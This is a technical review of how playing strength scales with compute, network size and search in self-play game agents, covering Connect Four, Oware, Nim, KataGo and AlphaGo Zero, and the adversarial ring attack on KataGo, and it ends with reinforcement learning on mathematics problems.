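The published training curves of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both end in long stretches with little improvement. Neumann and Gros extended their trend for the best network size at each level of compute to the amount DeepMind had used, and found that both systems' networks were far smaller than the predicted best size. If the trend holds at that scale, networks up to a hundred times larger would have played better for the same training compute.

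Neumann and Gros present this as a conditional estimate and leave open whether the same law applies to Go, chess and shogi. Those games have much larger boards and more legal moves than Connect Four, and different ways of winning. DeepMind also used residual networks, a deeper design that processes the board with small repeated filters, while Neumann and Gros used plain fully connected layers.

The estimate also depends on a very long extrapolation. Neumann and Gros's largest runs used about 10^16 operations (10,000 training steps, about 6,500 new positions per step, 300 network evaluations per position and roughly half a million operations per evaluation). AlphaGo Zero used more than 10^23, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*. Over seven orders of magnitude, an error of 0.1 in the exponent changes the predicted size by a factor of five. Hilton and colleagues note a larger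 error in language-model pretraining, where early measurements put the corresponding exponent at about 0.73 and a more careful study later found about 0.50. A correction of that size would change the prediction for AlphaGo Zero about fortyfold. Neumann and Gros warn that better training settings could shift their exponents in a similar way, and they put more weight on the existence of the power laws than on the values of the exponents. They also repeated the estimate with a lower exponent from a third game, Oware. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero still appeared too small, but by much less.

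Counting parameters may also exaggerate the gap. A fully connected network uses each weight in one multiplication per evaluation. AlphaGo Zero applies the same filters at every point of a 19×19 board, so it uses most of its weights 361 times. Hilton and colleagues found that operations per evaluation can be a better measure of size than parameters when networks differ in this way. By that measure, AlphaGo Zero was up to 361 times larger, relative to a fully connected network, than it was by parameter count. This difference could eliminate a hundredfold shortfall.

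Comparisons with language models also leave it unclear whether larger networks would have helped. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, cite an estimate that GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, took only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero. But Hilton and colleagues found that the best network for a video game was consistently smaller than the best language model for the same compute, in some cases by several orders of magnitude. They suspect that the delay between an action and its reward makes each interaction less informative, so an agent needs more interactions for a network of a given size. The long plateaus in DeepMind's curves are more direct evidence that larger networks would have helped, and developers have since trained larger networks on Go.

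### A fixed budget per move

DeepMind may also have had a good reason to prefer smaller networks. A larger network takes longer to evaluate each position, so an agent with a time limit on each move can search fewer positions. The size law doesn't account for this because every agent searched 300 positions, whatever its network size.

Neumann and Gros tested the effect with converged Connect Four networks, giving every agent the same compute budget per move and reducing its search in proportion to the compute needed to evaluate its network. Among the smaller networks, strength still increased with size at every budget. Beyond a certain size, which grew with the budget, strength stopped following the trend. With the largest budgets, strength again followed a power law for all but the biggest networks, but with an exponent much lower than 0.88. The smallest agents searched up to a hundred times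 as many positions as the largest, which made up for part of their disadvantage.

The value of search at different budgets helps explain why larger networks stop helping. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a chess network by self-play and rated it with different amounts of search. Going from 100 to 1,000 searches per move added about 470 Elo points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 added about 140. With the same compute, a network ten times larger would have to give up nine tenths of its search. If the larger network were worth 350 points, as in Connect Four, the trade would make the agent stronger at 100,000 searches per move and weaker at 1,000. Because these figures come from different games, they illustrate the trade-off but don't predict where it balances in either game.

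A developer who expects to use an agent heavily may therefore train a small network past its compute-optimal stopping point. This uses training compute inefficiently but produces a stronger player with the same compute per move. The late plateaus in AlphaGo Zero's training are consistent with this choice but don't show that DeepMind made it for this reason.

### The difference from Hex

The compute exponent of 0.55 is less than half the exponent of about 1.3 that Neumann and Gros derive from Jones's Hex results. To win two games out of three, a Connect Four or Pentago agent needs about 3.5 times its opponent's training compute, while the fitted Hex slope implies about 1.7 times.

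Neumann and Gros do not know why. The games themselves may be responsible, although Connect Four and Pentago have almost the same exponent despite very different numbers of legal moves. The design of the networks may also be responsible. Jones made networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros changed only the width, relying on a finding from language models that a network's shape matters little once it has at least two layers. If depth matters more in board games, they may have left the best networks at high compute out of their frontier, making it rise too slowly.

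The training settings could matter too. Jones's agents searched 64 positions per move instead of 300, and Neumann and Gros list the amount of search, how often the network learns, and how often self-play switches to the updated version among the settings most likely to affect the exponents. They also added a little randomness to the agents' moves in rated games, since two agents would otherwise have repeated the same game. Randomness brings ratings closer together, so they kept it low, but some distortion may remain.

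In Jones's toy model, the player who draws the highest random number wins, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 400 Elo points. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this slope as a reference for language-model agents, because independent attempts would improve at that rate. The same increase in compute adds 510 points in Hex but only 220 in Connect Four and Pentago.

Zheng and colleagues' single-player results look closer to the lower figure. They created ratings by giving two agents the same level and counting the higher score as a win, and found gains of 241 and 224 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. The resemblance to 220 may be a coincidence, because the slope depends on the game's randomness as well as on how fast the agents learn. If luck plays a large part in individual levels, the weaker agent wins more often and the ratings move closer together. At 10^19 operations,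 a hundred times the largest budget used in the fit, both agents were about 80 points below the prediction. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase in compute added only about 100 points.

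## Oware, Checkers and Nim: plateaus below perfect play

In Connect Four and Pentago, larger networks played better until they came close to perfect play. Oware at first seemed to follow the same pattern. In this African board game, two players sow 48 seeds around twelve pits and try to capture more than half. In 2022, Neumann and Gros found that playing strength grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.45. They warned that the trend would break for large networks if the training settings did not change with size, or if the agents reached perfect play.

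*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* reports results for Oware and Checkers agents trained with the settings used for Connect Four and Pentago. In both games, Elo rose steadily with network size up to a point and then fell, a pattern known as inverse scaling. In Oware, the training settings caused the peak. Agents trained with other settings reached higher ratings, so those at the peak were not playing perfectly. Lack of capacity can't explain the peak either, since a wide network can copy a narrow one exactly by setting its extra connections to zero.

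### How a larger network can play worse

The explanation that Neumann and Gros propose starts with how often each position occurs in self-play. If n is a position's rank, counting from the most common, then

frequency ∝ 1/n^α

This is Zipf's law, best known from word counts in natural languages. The exponent α was between 0.75 and 1.05 in the four games and hardly differed between large and small agents.

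A game's branching is almost enough on its own to produce this law. Suppose players choose at random from seven moves each turn, and no two sequences of moves lead to the same position. Each of the 7 positions after the first move occurs in one game in 7, each of the 49 after the second in one in 49, and each of the 343 after the third in one in 343. Frequency therefore falls in steps, roughly in proportion to 1/n. In real games, the rules and purposeful play smooth these steps into a line.

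Networks are most accurate on the positions that come up most often. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros ranked positions from most to least frequent and compared the networks' estimates with a solver's results. The error rose with rank. The common positions are mostly openings, which are also the hardest to solve, and the time the solver needed fell exponentially with rank. Larger networks had clearly lower errors on these positions. Neumann and Gros had earlier found that size hardly affected the error, but that result came from random games.

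In Connect Four and Pentago, players add pieces to the board, so the number of possible positions keeps growing and few late positions are common. In Oware and Checkers, captures empty the board, so games that diverged from the same starting position converge again on a small set of endings. For example, two kings can stand on the 32 playable squares of a Checkers board in only 32 × 31 = 992 ways, so the same positions recur across many games. In Oware, the hundred most common positions are all openings, but from about rank 164 onwards more than 80% are late positions.

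In Oware, larger networks had lower error on late positions but higher error on early ones. During training, the largest network's error on early positions fell, levelled off and then rose again, while its error on late positions kept falling. Its average error improved even as it lost what it had learned about openings. A small network has room for little beyond the openings, whereas a large one can also learn the endings, and doing so seems to have made it worse at openings. This weakened its play, because the search depends on the network's estimates in the opening. Near the end of a game there are few legal moves, and even an unguided search can find the best one.

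Neumann and Gros suggest that a network forgets openings more easily because their training labels change as both sides improve and the usual result from an opening position shifts. Near the end of a game, when one side is far ahead, the result hardly depends on skill, so those labels change less. Neumann and Gros cite Sokar and colleagues (2023), who showed that shifting labels can make some of a network's neurons inactive and so reduce its capacity.

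To see how this could trap a large network, suppose the labels for all openings change at once. A small network, which had learned little else, now has a high error, and further training makes it relearn the openings. A large network still predicts many endings correctly, so its overall error stays low. To relearn the openings, it would have to become less accurate on some endings, and it may get stuck.

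The loss curves fit this account, but Neumann and Gros present it as a hypothesis. They also write that removing the late turns from the training data is not enough to solve the problem in Oware, which counts against the simplest version of it. The evidence is weaker in Checkers, because late positions become dominant gradually and measuring the change would take far more games. Go does not narrow this way, and a chess game can end in checkmate with many pieces still on the board, so there is no particular reason on this account to expect inverse scaling in either game.

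### The quanta theory

The study was also a test of an idea about language models. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, or quanta, which it learns in order from the most to the least often used. Each quantum takes up the same amount of capacity, so the number learned, n, is proportional to the number of parameters, N. If the k-th quantum has a frequency proportional to 1/k^α, the combined frequency of those not yet learned is proportional to n^(1−α). The prediction error L then follows

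L − L∞ ∝ 1/N^(α−1)

where L∞ is the error that remains however large the network is. Many abrupt steps add up to a smooth power law.

In Connect Four, error rises with rank in a way that agrees with the order of learning in this theory. For a more direct test, Neumann and Gros varied the temperature, T, in rated Connect Four games. An agent picks each move with a probability proportional to the move's visit count in the search raised to the power 1/T, so lowering T makes it choose the most-visited moves more often. Lowering T made the tail of the Zipf curve steeper and raised the exponent that relates playing strength to network size. The comparison used only temperatures below about T = 0.5, where the agents' chance of choosing an optimal move was constant, so better move choice does not explain the change.

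This supports part of the theory. The networks had already finished training, so the experiment shows that the mix of positions in the rated games affects the size law, but not that frequency in training determines what a network learns. The relationship between the two exponents was also curved, whereas the theory predicts a straight line. At temperatures below 0.05, a few repeated games supplied 75% to 90% of all positions played, so it is unclear how much the tail of the distribution mattered.

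Other results don't fit the theory. Under the theory, error should jump suddenly from low on everything the network has learned to high on the rest, but in Connect Four it rises smoothly. Neumann and Gros think this is because what an agent learns about one position often helps with similar ones, so positions are not independent quanta. The exponents don't fit either if each position counts as a quantum. With α = 1.05, a network ten times larger would remove only 11% of the avoidable error, and with α below 1 the formula gives no improvement. The theory also doesn't explain forgetting, since a larger network should learn additional quanta and keep the common ones.

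Neumann and Gros acknowledge that positions are only a stand-in for whatever the agents learn. Their main analysis also leaves out positions that occurred only once, although these make up most of the distinct positions in training. The theory is about prediction error, and nobody has worked out how that relates to Elo.

### Nim

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A short rule gives perfect play. The player writes the heap sizes in binary, one below the other, and counts the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, any move that makes every count even wins. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the binary numbers are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001, and the counts are 1, 2, 2 and 5. Taking the whole heap of nine changes them to 0, 2, 2 and 4, so that move wins.

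In *Impartial Games* (2022, revised 2026), Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style agents on this board and on boards with a sixth heap of 11 and a seventh of 13. They measured how often the value network correctly classified positions as won or lost. The last column below, calculated from the rule, gives the score for labelling every position as won.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Search simulations per move | Value network's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "won" |
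|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% | 93.6% |

Zhou and Riis treat 50% as the score for guessing and 90% as a success. But on the five-heap board, whatever the sizes of the first four heaps, exactly one of the ten possible sizes of the fifth makes the position lost, so the network could have scored 90% by calling every position won, without learning anything about the rule. Its choice of moves is better evidence. On five heaps, the network's preferred move was a winning move much more often than a random move would be, but on seven heaps it was hardly better than random.

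The usual measures of progress did not reveal this failure. Zhou and Riis rated each new agent against all its predecessors, and even on seven heaps its Elo rose for about 420 training iterations before levelling off. The training loss also fell, although the agent learned almost nothing about which positions are won.

Starting every game from the same position can also hide an agent's mistakes in other positions. On the six-heap board, the network gave 92.8% of its probability to a winning first move, although it was unreliable in other positions. Zhou and Riis call an agent that wins from the starting position a champion, and one that plays correctly from every position an expert. Elo from ordinary games measures only how well an agent plays from the starting position.

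More search helped in some positions but not in others. With heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, a search of 1,024 simulations rarely tried the only winning move, but a search of 65,536 found it. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the winning move is to take seven from the heap of nine. The network gave taking eight a probability of 97.4%, and after about 4.2 million simulations the search had tried the winning move only about nine times.

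At the start of the seven-heap game, the network gave nearly equal probabilities to all 49 moves. Zhou and Riis list three winning moves, but one is wrong because the winning move from the heap of nine takes three counters, not seven. After 4.2 million simulations, the two correct moves had 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits, each less than an equal share.

### Why the rule is hard to learn

The parity of a string of binary digits is whether it has an odd or even number of 1s. Changing any one digit changes the parity, so if the digits are random, someone who knows all but one of them can do no better than guess. Training usually works by small improvements, because a partly correct pattern gives partly correct predictions, but with parity a partial pattern may give no improvement. In Go, by contrast, seeing most of the board is enough for a reasonable guess at the winner.

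Self-play makes this worse by producing wrong labels. Early in training, the agents play almost at random, so the winner of a game is often not the side that had the winning position. In *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou and Riis, 2023), a modest share of wrong labels reduced networks to guessing on moderately long strings of digits. In an example from *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024), the result of a game has 50 independent chances of being reversed, each with a probability of 1%, and the recorded winner is right only 68% of the time. A network trained on such labels guides the search poorly, so the next games are no better.

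Parity matters in some chess positions too. Zhou and Riis gave Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, a pawn ending built to work like a small Nim game. Its network gave a losing move a probability of 50.4%, but the search corrected the mistake after examining a few positions. Search can often correct the network's mistakes when the calculation is short.

Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to test whether the network was the cause. In the first, they replaced it with lookup tables storing a separate policy and value for every position. On five heaps, the tables gave the right move about twice as often as the network had. In the second, they gave each player their own heaps, so that the best strategy was always to take one counter. The network learned this within ten iterations.

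These results show that the training program worked, but they are weaker evidence about parity. The table was no better than the network at judging who was winning, even though that judgment depends on the same rule, and Zhou and Riis tested the table only on the smallest board. The game with separate heaps also removes much more than parity, since the same kind of move is best in every position.

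Networks can represent the rule, at least on small boards. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network whose weights were set by hand, without training, and which never lost from any of the 448 winning positions in a three-heap game. Riis proves that a restricted class of shallow networks cannot compute parity for boards of every size, but the networks in these experiments are not in that class.

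The failure on seven heaps therefore most likely comes from the training, and a different method might avoid it. Zhou and Riis do not claim to show that AlphaZero can't master Nim. They used one type of network, with a single layer of 128 units, and did not test the full range of settings. If each iteration used 100 games, as they describe, 500 iterations would be only 50,000 games.

### What a plateau can show

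Some curves do show what causes a plateau. If a larger network of the same design ends up weaker, as in Oware, the training recipe is the cause. If larger networks level off at higher ratings, size is limiting the smaller ones, provided all the networks have finished improving.

When networks of every size level off at the same rating, they may all play perfectly, or they may all have failed to learn the same thing. Without an outside check like the Connect Four solver, the flat Elo curve in seven-heap Nim could be mistaken for mastery of a simple game.

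It is also hard to know whether a network has finished improving. *PureTD* (2026) describes backgammon networks trained until at least ten million further games changed their strength by less than 0.0005 points per game. The paper says a small to moderate improvement is still likely, because smaller networks had improved when their training continued. Braun switched to a larger chess network partway through training, and it regained its predecessor's strength but did not exceed it before training ended. The training recipe may have reached its limit, or the network may have needed more time. Games were still needed to compare networks, because the one Braun chose by prediction error was the weaker player.

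Even a clear plateau can be temporary. In a supervised Nim experiment with 20 heaps, Riis trained a network on a million examples with correct answers, showing it both the current position and the one before. Its accuracy stayed near 54% for a time, then rose to 88% after 45 passes through the data and above 99.9% by the end. This was a single run, and self-play would not have provided the correct answers. But the network was already close to the full rule during the plateau. All but two of its 46,206 wrong answers on the test positions were wrong only in the last binary digit, and the accuracy curve did not show how close they were.

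## Go: long training runs, larger networks and search

No computer can play 19×19 Go perfectly, so researchers can only compare a Go program with other players, not measure its distance from perfect play as they can in Hex or Connect Four. But developers have trained Go networks for far longer than Hex or Connect Four agents, and people have since searched hard for the weaknesses that programs with high ratings can still have.

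### The two AlphaGo Zero runs

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time from random play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a smaller and a larger network, both built from residual blocks, each a pair of filter layers.

| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Residual blocks | 20 | 40 |
| Training time | about 3 days | about 40 days |
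| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training steps, with 2,048 positions each | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Match result | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

AlphaGo Lee was the version that beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Master was a later version, trained partly on human games, that beat top professionals 60–0 online.

Both training curves flatten towards the end. Silver and colleagues show them only as graphs, but other results indicate roughly how high they reached. In a tournament with five seconds per move, the larger network was rated 5,185, AlphaGo Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Lee 3,739. The smaller network did not play in that tournament, but it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 in a separate match. With a lead of 600 Elo points, it would have had only about a 4% chance of winning every game, so its lead was probably larger. This would put its rating above about 4,300,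 although the match allowed two hours per side rather than five seconds per move. How far above is unclear, since a lead of 800 or 1,500 points could easily produce the same score. DeepMind (2017) published a graph of the 40-day run with AlphaGo Lee at about 3,500 and AlphaGo Master at about 4,750, which shows how much such ratings depend on the conditions of the games.

The larger network played six times as many games as the smaller one, and each evaluation took about twice the compute. If the games and searches were equally long, the second run used about twelve times the self-play compute of the first. The gain was perhaps 850 points or less. DeepMind enlarged the network, trained it for longer and retuned the search, so we can't tell from the two runs how much each change contributed.

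### The network with and without search

The tournament included the larger network without search, always playing the move to which it gave the highest probability. Its rating was 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that used search and 176 graphics processors (GPUs) to beat the European champion, a professional, in 2015.

Search added another 2,130 points. According to the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. That win rate is too small to measure directly, so the 2,130-point estimate depends on games against programs of intermediate strength. During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. At that speed, it could run about 20,000 in five seconds, or perhaps half as many with the larger network. Each tenfold increase in search therefore added about 500 points on average.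 The early increases probably added more than the later ones, as in Braun's chess experiments.

The gap is surprisingly large given that the network had spent 40 days learning to predict the search's choices. The network may have been too small to learn more of them, which would fit Neumann and Gros's estimate that DeepMind's networks were undersized. Some positions may also need move-by-move calculation that a network of fixed depth cannot do in one pass.

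Training curves are usually measured with a fixed thinking time. Silver (2018) rates AlphaZero over 700,000 training steps in chess, shogi and Go, with one second per move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) also varied the thinking time in chess and shogi. AlphaZero's rating rose faster with more time than those of Stockfish and Elmo, the leading conventional programs, even though it examined about 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish examined 70 million. The network's evaluations made each additional position more useful. These curves did not include Go, and they show relative gains over a limited range of times, so they can't be used to determine when more thinking time would stop helping.

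### KataGo

The longest public series of Go networks comes from KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes training it from random play in 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, had used about 74 GPU-years. KataGo was slightly stronger, winning 239 of 400 games when both programs searched 1,600 positions per move. Wu estimates that KataGo needed about one fiftieth as much compute as ELF and one tenth as much as Leela Zero, a volunteer project. The Leela Zero comparison is rough because some of that project's data was missing, its early training had bugs, and it sometimes trained on ELF's games.

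Wu increased the network size during the run. While one network played, the next larger one trained on the same games, and it took over once its prediction error had fallen to the smaller network's level. The table shows the four networks from that run and two later ones, with compute estimated as the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels (the filters in each layer).

| Blocks × channels | Period | Compute per evaluation, relative to the first |
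|---|---|---|
| 6 × 96 | first 0.75 days | 1 |
| 10 × 128 | to day 1.75 | 3 |
| 15 × 192 | to day 7.5 | 10 |
| 20 × 256 | to day 19 | 24 |
| 40 × 256 | strongest network in 2022 | 47 |
| 60 × 320 | released in May 2023 | 111 |

In practice, this schedule follows the compute frontier, since a larger network replaces each one before its plateau wastes much compute. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that the strongest network of 2022 took more than 15,000 GPU-days to train, about 30 times as many as the original 19-day run. According to the release notes for KataGo's latest major version, transformers, the type of network used in language models, are generally much stronger than KataGo's existing design for the same compute.

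### Better methods or more compute

For AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues measured how much better methods gain from the same data by training four networks on one set of self-play games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's plain convolutional design with residual blocks added more than 600 Elo points. Using a single network to choose moves and judge positions, instead of two separate ones, added about 600 more. Part of the second gain came from faster evaluation, since the players had a fixed time per move, but the combined network also judged positions more accurately.

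Wu tested KataGo's methods by removing them one at a time from training runs of about two days. The table's middle column shows how much lower the rating was without each method after the same amount of self-play compute. The last column shows how much longer training took to reach that lower rating.

| Method removed | Elo points lost | Increase in training time |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the search size between moves | 87 | 1.37 times |
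| Forced exploration, with wasted visits removed from the targets | 53 | 1.25 times |
| Sharing information across the whole board | 176 | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Predicting the score and the owner of each point | 190 | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and rules | 161 | 1.55 times |

The search size matters because AlphaZero's two training targets favor different sizes. Each game gives only one result for learning to judge positions, so many quick games are best for that. Learning to choose moves requires searches deep enough to improve on the network's first guess. KataGo therefore searched deeply on a quarter of its moves, with 600 simulations at first and 1,000 later. It searched the rest with 100 and later 200, and left those moves out of the training data. Predicting who would own each point of the board also helped, because ownership shows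 which regions the network misjudged. Wu gives the example of a game lost because of one misjudged region, which the result alone doesn't identify.

The six factors multiply to about nine, well short of fifty. Wu thinks nine is an underestimate because several methods were still becoming more useful when the test runs ended. He attributes some of the remaining gap to differences in engineering. Growing the network in stages may also have contributed, but every test run kept that feature, so its effect was not measured. At least one of the six gains is specific to Go, so a developer working on another problem could not expect the full factor.

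The same table allows a rough estimate of how much rating the program gained from extra compute. The version without forced exploration, for example, ended 53 points lower. The full version had reached that lower rating with 1/1.25 of its final compute, so it gained the last 53 points while its compute grew by a factor of 1.25, a rate of about 550 points for a tenfold increase. The row for score and ownership covers a longer stretch of the same run and gives a rate of about 870, so the gains were already slowing. Both rates are higher than the 510 points in Hex and the 220 in Connect Four and Pentago. But they come from the first two days of training, when the program was still approaching professional strength, so they are weak evidence about the later thirtyfold increase in compute.

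In KataGo, better methods mainly reduced the compute needed to reach a given strength. Wu's runs were too short to show whether the methods also raised the level at which a network stops improving. Three of the methods (forced exploration, sharing information across the board and predicting replies) had little effect early on and more later, so a developer who tested them only briefly might have dropped them.

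### Jang's rebuild

In 2026, Eric Jang built a new Go program to find out whether faster hardware had made KataGo's methods unnecessary. Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the work ran on about $10,000 of donated compute, including about $4,000 for exploratory research and $3,000 for the final run. Jang reports in the project's code repository, *AutoGo*, that the best model won 77% of its games against a recent KataGo network.

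Several complications turned out to be unnecessary. Jang replaced the usual distributed system, in which playing and learning run at the same time, with a simple loop that alternated between them. Varying the number of simulations made little difference, and the program did not need KataGo's additional prediction targets. The choice of network design also mattered little, and Jang tried hard but failed to make transformers outperform residual networks at this budget. Training on 9×9 boards helped because the network learned to judge finished positions there and could apply that knowledge to the full board.

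The program that reached 77%, however, had trained against KataGo, so it benefited from the compute used to train its opponent. Jang says the additional targets are unnecessary given such a strong starting point, and was still testing whether the simple recipe would work from random play. The $3,000 is therefore the cost of catching up with an existing program, and can't be compared directly with what DeepMind spent. The win rate is also hard to interpret, because a program trained to beat one opponent may have learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses as well as to play better Go.

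Jang originally hoped to use scaling laws to design a strong program without KataGo's methods. Jang first trained networks of different sizes to predict an expert program's moves in games it had generated. The results could be plotted as scaling curves, but the code that labeled positions with the search's choices had bugs. Jang concluded that such curves may only describe bad data, and that a developer needs a working system before measuring how it scales.

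A plateau can come from the data even when the training code works as intended. An experiment in Jang's project, *Datasetv4 Scaling Laws* (2026), trained four networks on a fixed set of about 6.6 million Go positions. The largest had 964 million parameters, 120 times as many as the smallest. All four reached almost the same lowest error on held-out positions, between 2.462 and 2.467, though the largest used 67 times as much compute to get there. With further training, the error rose as the networks memorized their examples, and it rose faster in the larger ones.

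The experiment's report concludes that the dataset set the limit, and suggests noisy labels, too little variety or an uninformative training signal as possible reasons. The matching errors rule out size as the main obstacle, but the networks differed in how often they predicted the winner correctly. At its lowest error, the smallest network did so in 54% of positions, and a network with 472 million parameters did so in 64%. Better judgment of positions might have made the larger network a stronger player when combined with search, but the experiment included no games. In self-play, a developer who reaches this kind of limit can generate more positions.

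### Beating a superhuman program

A program can have a very high rating and still be far from perfect play. Wang and colleagues showed this by training adversaries, which are programs trained to beat a particular opponent, against KataGo. The adversary started from random parameters and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies and look for positions that KataGo would misplay. The researchers began with weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

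The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. When Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hand-written rule, a new adversary found a much more serious weakness. This adversary let KataGo build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of such a game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

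The ring attack took about 14% of KataGo's training compute to develop. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, more than KataGo needs to beat the best human players. The attack won 82% of games at a million positions per move and 72% at ten million, though each of these two figures comes from only 50 games. In Elo terms, the attack's lead fell from about 620 points to 160 as KataGo's search grew more than 2,000-fold, a drop of about 135 points for each tenfold increase. If that rate continued, KataGo would need to search more than a hundred million positions per move to win half its games against the attack, and searching ten million took over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

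These results give a lower bound on KataGo's distance from perfect play. Go has no draws under the usual scoring, so one color always wins with perfect play. A perfect player who took each color half the time would score at least 50% against any opponent, but KataGo scored under 3% against the adversary. Failing to find a successful adversary would not show that a program was close to perfect.

The adversary's results also violate Elo's assumption that a single number can describe each player's strength. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. A rating calculated only from its games against KataGo would make the adversary the strongest Go player in the world. KataGo's rating summarizes its results against ordinary opponents well, because it has played many of them in positions typical of ordinary games. But perfect play requires responding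 correctly to every opponent, including one who plays badly in an unusual way. The Nim agents that won from the starting position but failed from others had the same problem on a smaller scale.

People can also use the attack without a computer's help. One member of the team, an expert Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. This player also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that a human professional would almost never lose with. Other people have used the attack against several other strong programs. Developers already knew about related weaknesses. Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, had written that otherwise superhuman programs had blind spots for certain unusual shapes and sometimes did worse than people in large-scale fights. But Wang and colleagues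 knew of nobody who had exploited this particular flaw, although KataGo had been in public use since 2019.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, the KataGo project started 0.08% of its self-play games in positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different version of the attack to win 47% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

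*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defenses. The table shows how newly trained adversaries performed in both studies. Each row may involve a different adversary, so differences between rows don't show whether KataGo was becoming safer.

| Defending program | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
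| KataGo in 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same network | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo in December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| The same network | 65,536 | 42% |

In each round of the nine-round defense, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it had just faced, usually in more than 95% of games, and the final version also beat all the earlier adversaries. But an adversary from outside the nine rounds, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of its games against the final version with a search of 512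 positions. This adversary also captured a ring, but the stones around the ring were arranged differently. People who understand the attack find these variants about equally easy to stop, so KataGo seems to have learned particular examples but not the general idea.

Another adversary found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo. It induced KataGo to needlessly give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board prevented KataGo from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions but was much less effective when KataGo searched more.

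Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the network's design was responsible. KataGo's convolutional filters cover small neighborhoods of the board, which might make a large ring hard to recognize. They trained a transformer-based program, which can relate distant points directly, to professional level, and ring attacks beat it as well. They suspect the cause is self-play. A program that always faces an opponent with its own strength and habits may rarely encounter a dangerous ring, so training may do little to correct how it evaluates one.

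Wang and colleagues needed more compute for each percentage point of win rate against the defended network than against the original, and they think that much more training of this kind might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit. In the nine-round experiment, when KataGo searched 1,024 positions per move instead of 256, the new adversary needed slightly more than four times as much compute to learn to exploit it, largely because each training game took more compute. Even so, the last adversary of the nine rounds used only 26% of the defender's training compute and won 42% of games when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move.

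## Mathematics problems: saturating curves in language-model training

Researchers know that the task ceiling on mathematics problems is a pass rate of about 1, but they don't know the ceiling in 19×19 Go. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the pass rate levelled off well below 1. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how the pass rate grows with training compute and which parts of the training method determine where it levels off.

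Most of their runs used a model with 8 billion parameters (8B). They first trained it on worked solutions, then ran verifiable-reward RL with several passes through a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. In the standard setup, each training step used 16 answers to each of 48 problems. The model could write about 12,000 tokens of reasoning before a fixed phrase was inserted to end it, and then had about 2,000 tokens for its solution. They measured the pass rate on the 1,000 held-out problems every 100 steps. The longest run took 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours.

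### The fitted curve

The pass rate rose quickly during roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues usually left out of their fits. After that, it followed the formula

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the pass rate and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the asymptote, so A − R₀ is the most that this training can add. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain, because the fraction equals 1/2 when C = C_mid. B determines how sharply the curve rises around that point.

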